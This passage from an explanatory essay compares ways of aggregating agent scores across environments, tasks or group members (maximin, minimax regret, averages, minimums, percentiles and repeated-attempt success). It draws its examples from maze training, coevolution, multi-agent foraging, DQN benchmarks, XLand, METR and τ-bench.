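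Even a perfect training method wouldn't have helped, because a single hopeless environment makes all agents equal under maximin. If one maze is impossible, a mouse that never moves scores the same as the best mouse. Even without hopeless environments, an agent gains nothing under maximin by scoring higher in any environment than the best possible score in the hardest one. Hopeless environments don't affect minimax regret, and the regret-based adversaries quickly dropped impossible mazes from their stores.

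A designer could instead remove the impossible mazes before training. In the corner task, a mouse that reaches the cheese after d steps scores 0.999^(d − 1), and no shortest path on the grid is longer than 128 steps, so the best possible score in any solvable maze is at least 0.88. Perfect maximin training on solvable mazes would require a score of at least 0.88 in every maze. The mouse would always have to find the cheese, although it could take longer than necessary when the cheese was close. The failure therefore came from including impossible mazes, and maximin is more promising where a designer can recognise and exclude impossible environments.

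Conditional value at risk, the average over a worst fraction of cases, would have a milder form of the same problem. If 18 percent of mazes are impossible, training on the worst tenth would use only impossible mazes, but the worst half would also include many solvable ones.

Minimax regret has a corresponding weakness when the agent can't tell which environment it is in. Suppose a mouse must choose between two identical doors, one of which has cheese behind it. Whatever the mouse does, its expected regret is at least half a point for one of the cheese's two possible positions. Once the mouse's largest regret is down to half a point, reducing smaller regrets in other mazes doesn't improve its score under minimax regret.

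### Training against opponents

The worst case can be a better measure than the average when an agent's opponents are learning too. Engineers often evolve two populations together, such as programs that attack and programs that defend, and score each candidate by its results against the current opponents. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, asked whether to use the average or the worst of these results.

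They analysed a simple game in which one side chooses a whole number x and the other chooses a whole number y. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choice, the score is

(x − β)(y − α)

where α and β are now fixed numbers that neither side knows. The x side wants a high score and the y side wants a low one. The solution is x = β and y = α, because neither side can then gain by changing its number alone. In each round, the algorithm makes several variants of the current x and y, plays every x against every y, and keeps the best of each.

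Suppose α and β are both 0, so the score is simply x times y. The current opponents are −1, 0 and 4, and the candidates for x are −2, 0 and 3:

| Candidate x | Against −1 | Against 0 | Against 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 12 | 3 | −3 |

Selecting x by its worst result gives 0, the solution. Selecting by average gives 3. The opponents' numbers are above 0 on average, so a larger x always has a higher average result, however far it is from the solution. The opponents respond by lowering y until it is negative, x then falls, and the two sides circle the solution. Their distance from the solution stays about the same within each quarter of the circle, but they tend to overshoot whenever they cross into the next quarter, so the circles grow.

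Hevia Fajardo and Lehre prove that, with the average, the number of rounds needed to find the solution is almost certain to grow at least exponentially with the starting distance. With the worst result, the number of rounds is at most

(starting distance)²/r − r

where r is how far a variant can differ from its parent. From a distance of 100 with r = 5, that is at most 1,995 rounds. The proofs concern slightly different algorithms, however. The variants are random in the proof about averages, while in the proof about worst results the algorithm tries every number within r of the parent.

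Experiments with random variants support the same conclusion. With the worst result as the measure, the number of games played grew more slowly than the square of the starting distance, for distances up to 250. With the average, the number of games grew extremely fast even at distances below ten. The pattern was similar when the players chose real numbers or strings of bits instead of whole numbers.

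The average fails here because the current opponents are a poor sample of future ones, who will have adapted, so these results don't show that it is a bad measure of a finished agent. A designer who knew how the opponents would respond could weight them correctly, as in the earlier example of burglars who study a security program. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre leave open whether their results apply to other games in which strategies can beat each other in a cycle.

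### Rewarding the weakest member

When several agents work together, a designer must also decide how to combine their scores. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) tested three ways in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group’s performance by its weakest member*. Four simulated agents collected food in a room for 100 time steps, and could signal to one another and hand food over. Every agent then received the same score, which was the mean, minimum or maximum of the four individual scores.

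The agents evolved over 50,000 generations, and the researchers repeated each experiment 40 times. In groups of four identical agents, the minimum and the mean led to about the same total food, and both led to more than the maximum did. The minimum produced an almost equal division, while the mean left larger differences. Under the maximum, one agent usually ended up with most of the food, either because the others kept out of its way or because they gave it theirs.

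A second experiment used a smaller room and reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards instead of evolving. The minimum again led to the most equal division. When one program controlled all four agents, the minimum and the mean both did better than the maximum.

These comparisons don't establish Schossau and colleagues' claim that their method makes a group more efficient than purely selfish agents, because all three schemes gave every member of a group the same reward, and using the minimum didn't increase the total compared with using the mean. They do show that equality reduced the total little, if at all, in this task. Food was plentiful and any agent could collect it, so the weakest member could always improve. If a wall had trapped one agent away from the food and the other agents, the group's minimum would have stayed at 0 whatever the others did, as in the impossible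 mazes.

### What averages hide in tests

People use test results to choose agents, and an average can mislead them. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran a learning algorithm called DQN 250 times on Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. A score above 300 counts as a solution. About 70 percent of the runs scored around 20, no better than random actions, and about 30 percent scored around 250. The mean is about 89, which suggests that DQN usually learns something, but most runs learned nothing.

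The best step size for DQN also depended on the measure. The step size controls how much DQN changes after each experience. Of the four compared, 1/1,024 gave the best results in the best cases, 1/512 gave the highest average and 1/128 gave the best results in the worst cases.

Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one group of settings for each algorithm across all environments, instead of tuning it separately for each environment. They first convert each score into the share of all recorded runs in the same environment that scored lower, so that environments with large scores don't dominate the average. Then they choose the settings with the highest average. With those settings, DeepQ, a close relative of DQN, did worse than random in two of six environments, though it had looked reliable when tuned separately for each.

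Choosing the settings by the worst environment instead gave very similar comparisons between algorithms. Like minimax regret, the converted scores have the drawback of depending on which other runs are in the pool, so adding a poor algorithm can change the order of the others.

A minimum over tests has the opposite fault from an average, because a single test can determine the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents for the corner task in batches of 256 mazes, and walls cut off the cheese in about 7 percent of mazes of that kind. If a batch contains even one such maze, every agent's minimum is 0.

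Another approach is to report more of the distribution of scores. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a huge collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds and games. A player earned a point for every time step its goal was met, for up to 900 steps. Players that start beside the object they need can earn more points than those that must first search for it, so raw scores from different games aren't comparable. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and tried to improve every percentile of the results instead of one overall number.

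We can do something similar with the table of three agents by dividing each score by the best score in the same environment and then sorting each agent's results:

| | Lowest | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent C | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1 |

B is at least as good as A at every position, and A is at least as good as C, so the order is B, A, C however much weight the low results get. This was partly luck, because with other scores one agent may lead at the bottom and another at the top, and someone must then decide which matters more. The order also depends on the scale, because A leads B at the top without the division. Stooke and colleagues redefined their scale with each new generation of agents, as the best known results improved.

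The paper reports that its final agent earned some reward in every test level that humans could solve. Leaving out impossible levels makes this a meaningful statement about the agent's worst results. But the standard is low, because an agent that met its goal for one step out of 900 would satisfy it.

### Demanding reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released that year, succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes.

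METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. For this model, the odds were even at 60 minutes and four to one at 15 minutes, so they doubled each time the length halved. If the curve held for shorter tasks, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about seven minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 36 seconds.

The last figure is only an extrapolation. To be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure, and one faulty task could spoil the result. A stricter success threshold can also change how models rank. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it had the longest 50 percent length so far, but its 80 percent length was slightly shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

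Other tests require an agent to succeed on every one of several attempts at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did this in *τ-bench*, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the share it completed on all eight of eight attempts was below 25 percent. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, and its attempts are independent, the measure for k attempts is

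fitness = E[ pᵏ ]

where the average is over tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both complete 90 percent of tasks on a single attempt. Over eight attempts, the first agent's result falls to 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, and the second agent's stays at 90 percent.

This measure therefore penalizes reliance on luck within a task, but not differences between tasks. It never ranks an agent with equal chances on every task above another agent with the same average success rate. Taking the minimum over tasks would rank the agent with equal chances above one that always fails some tasks. The agent that always fails some tasks is the better choice for someone who can identify those tasks in advance and give them to a person. The agent with equal chances is better for someone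 who can't do this and for whom repeated failure on one task would be a disaster.
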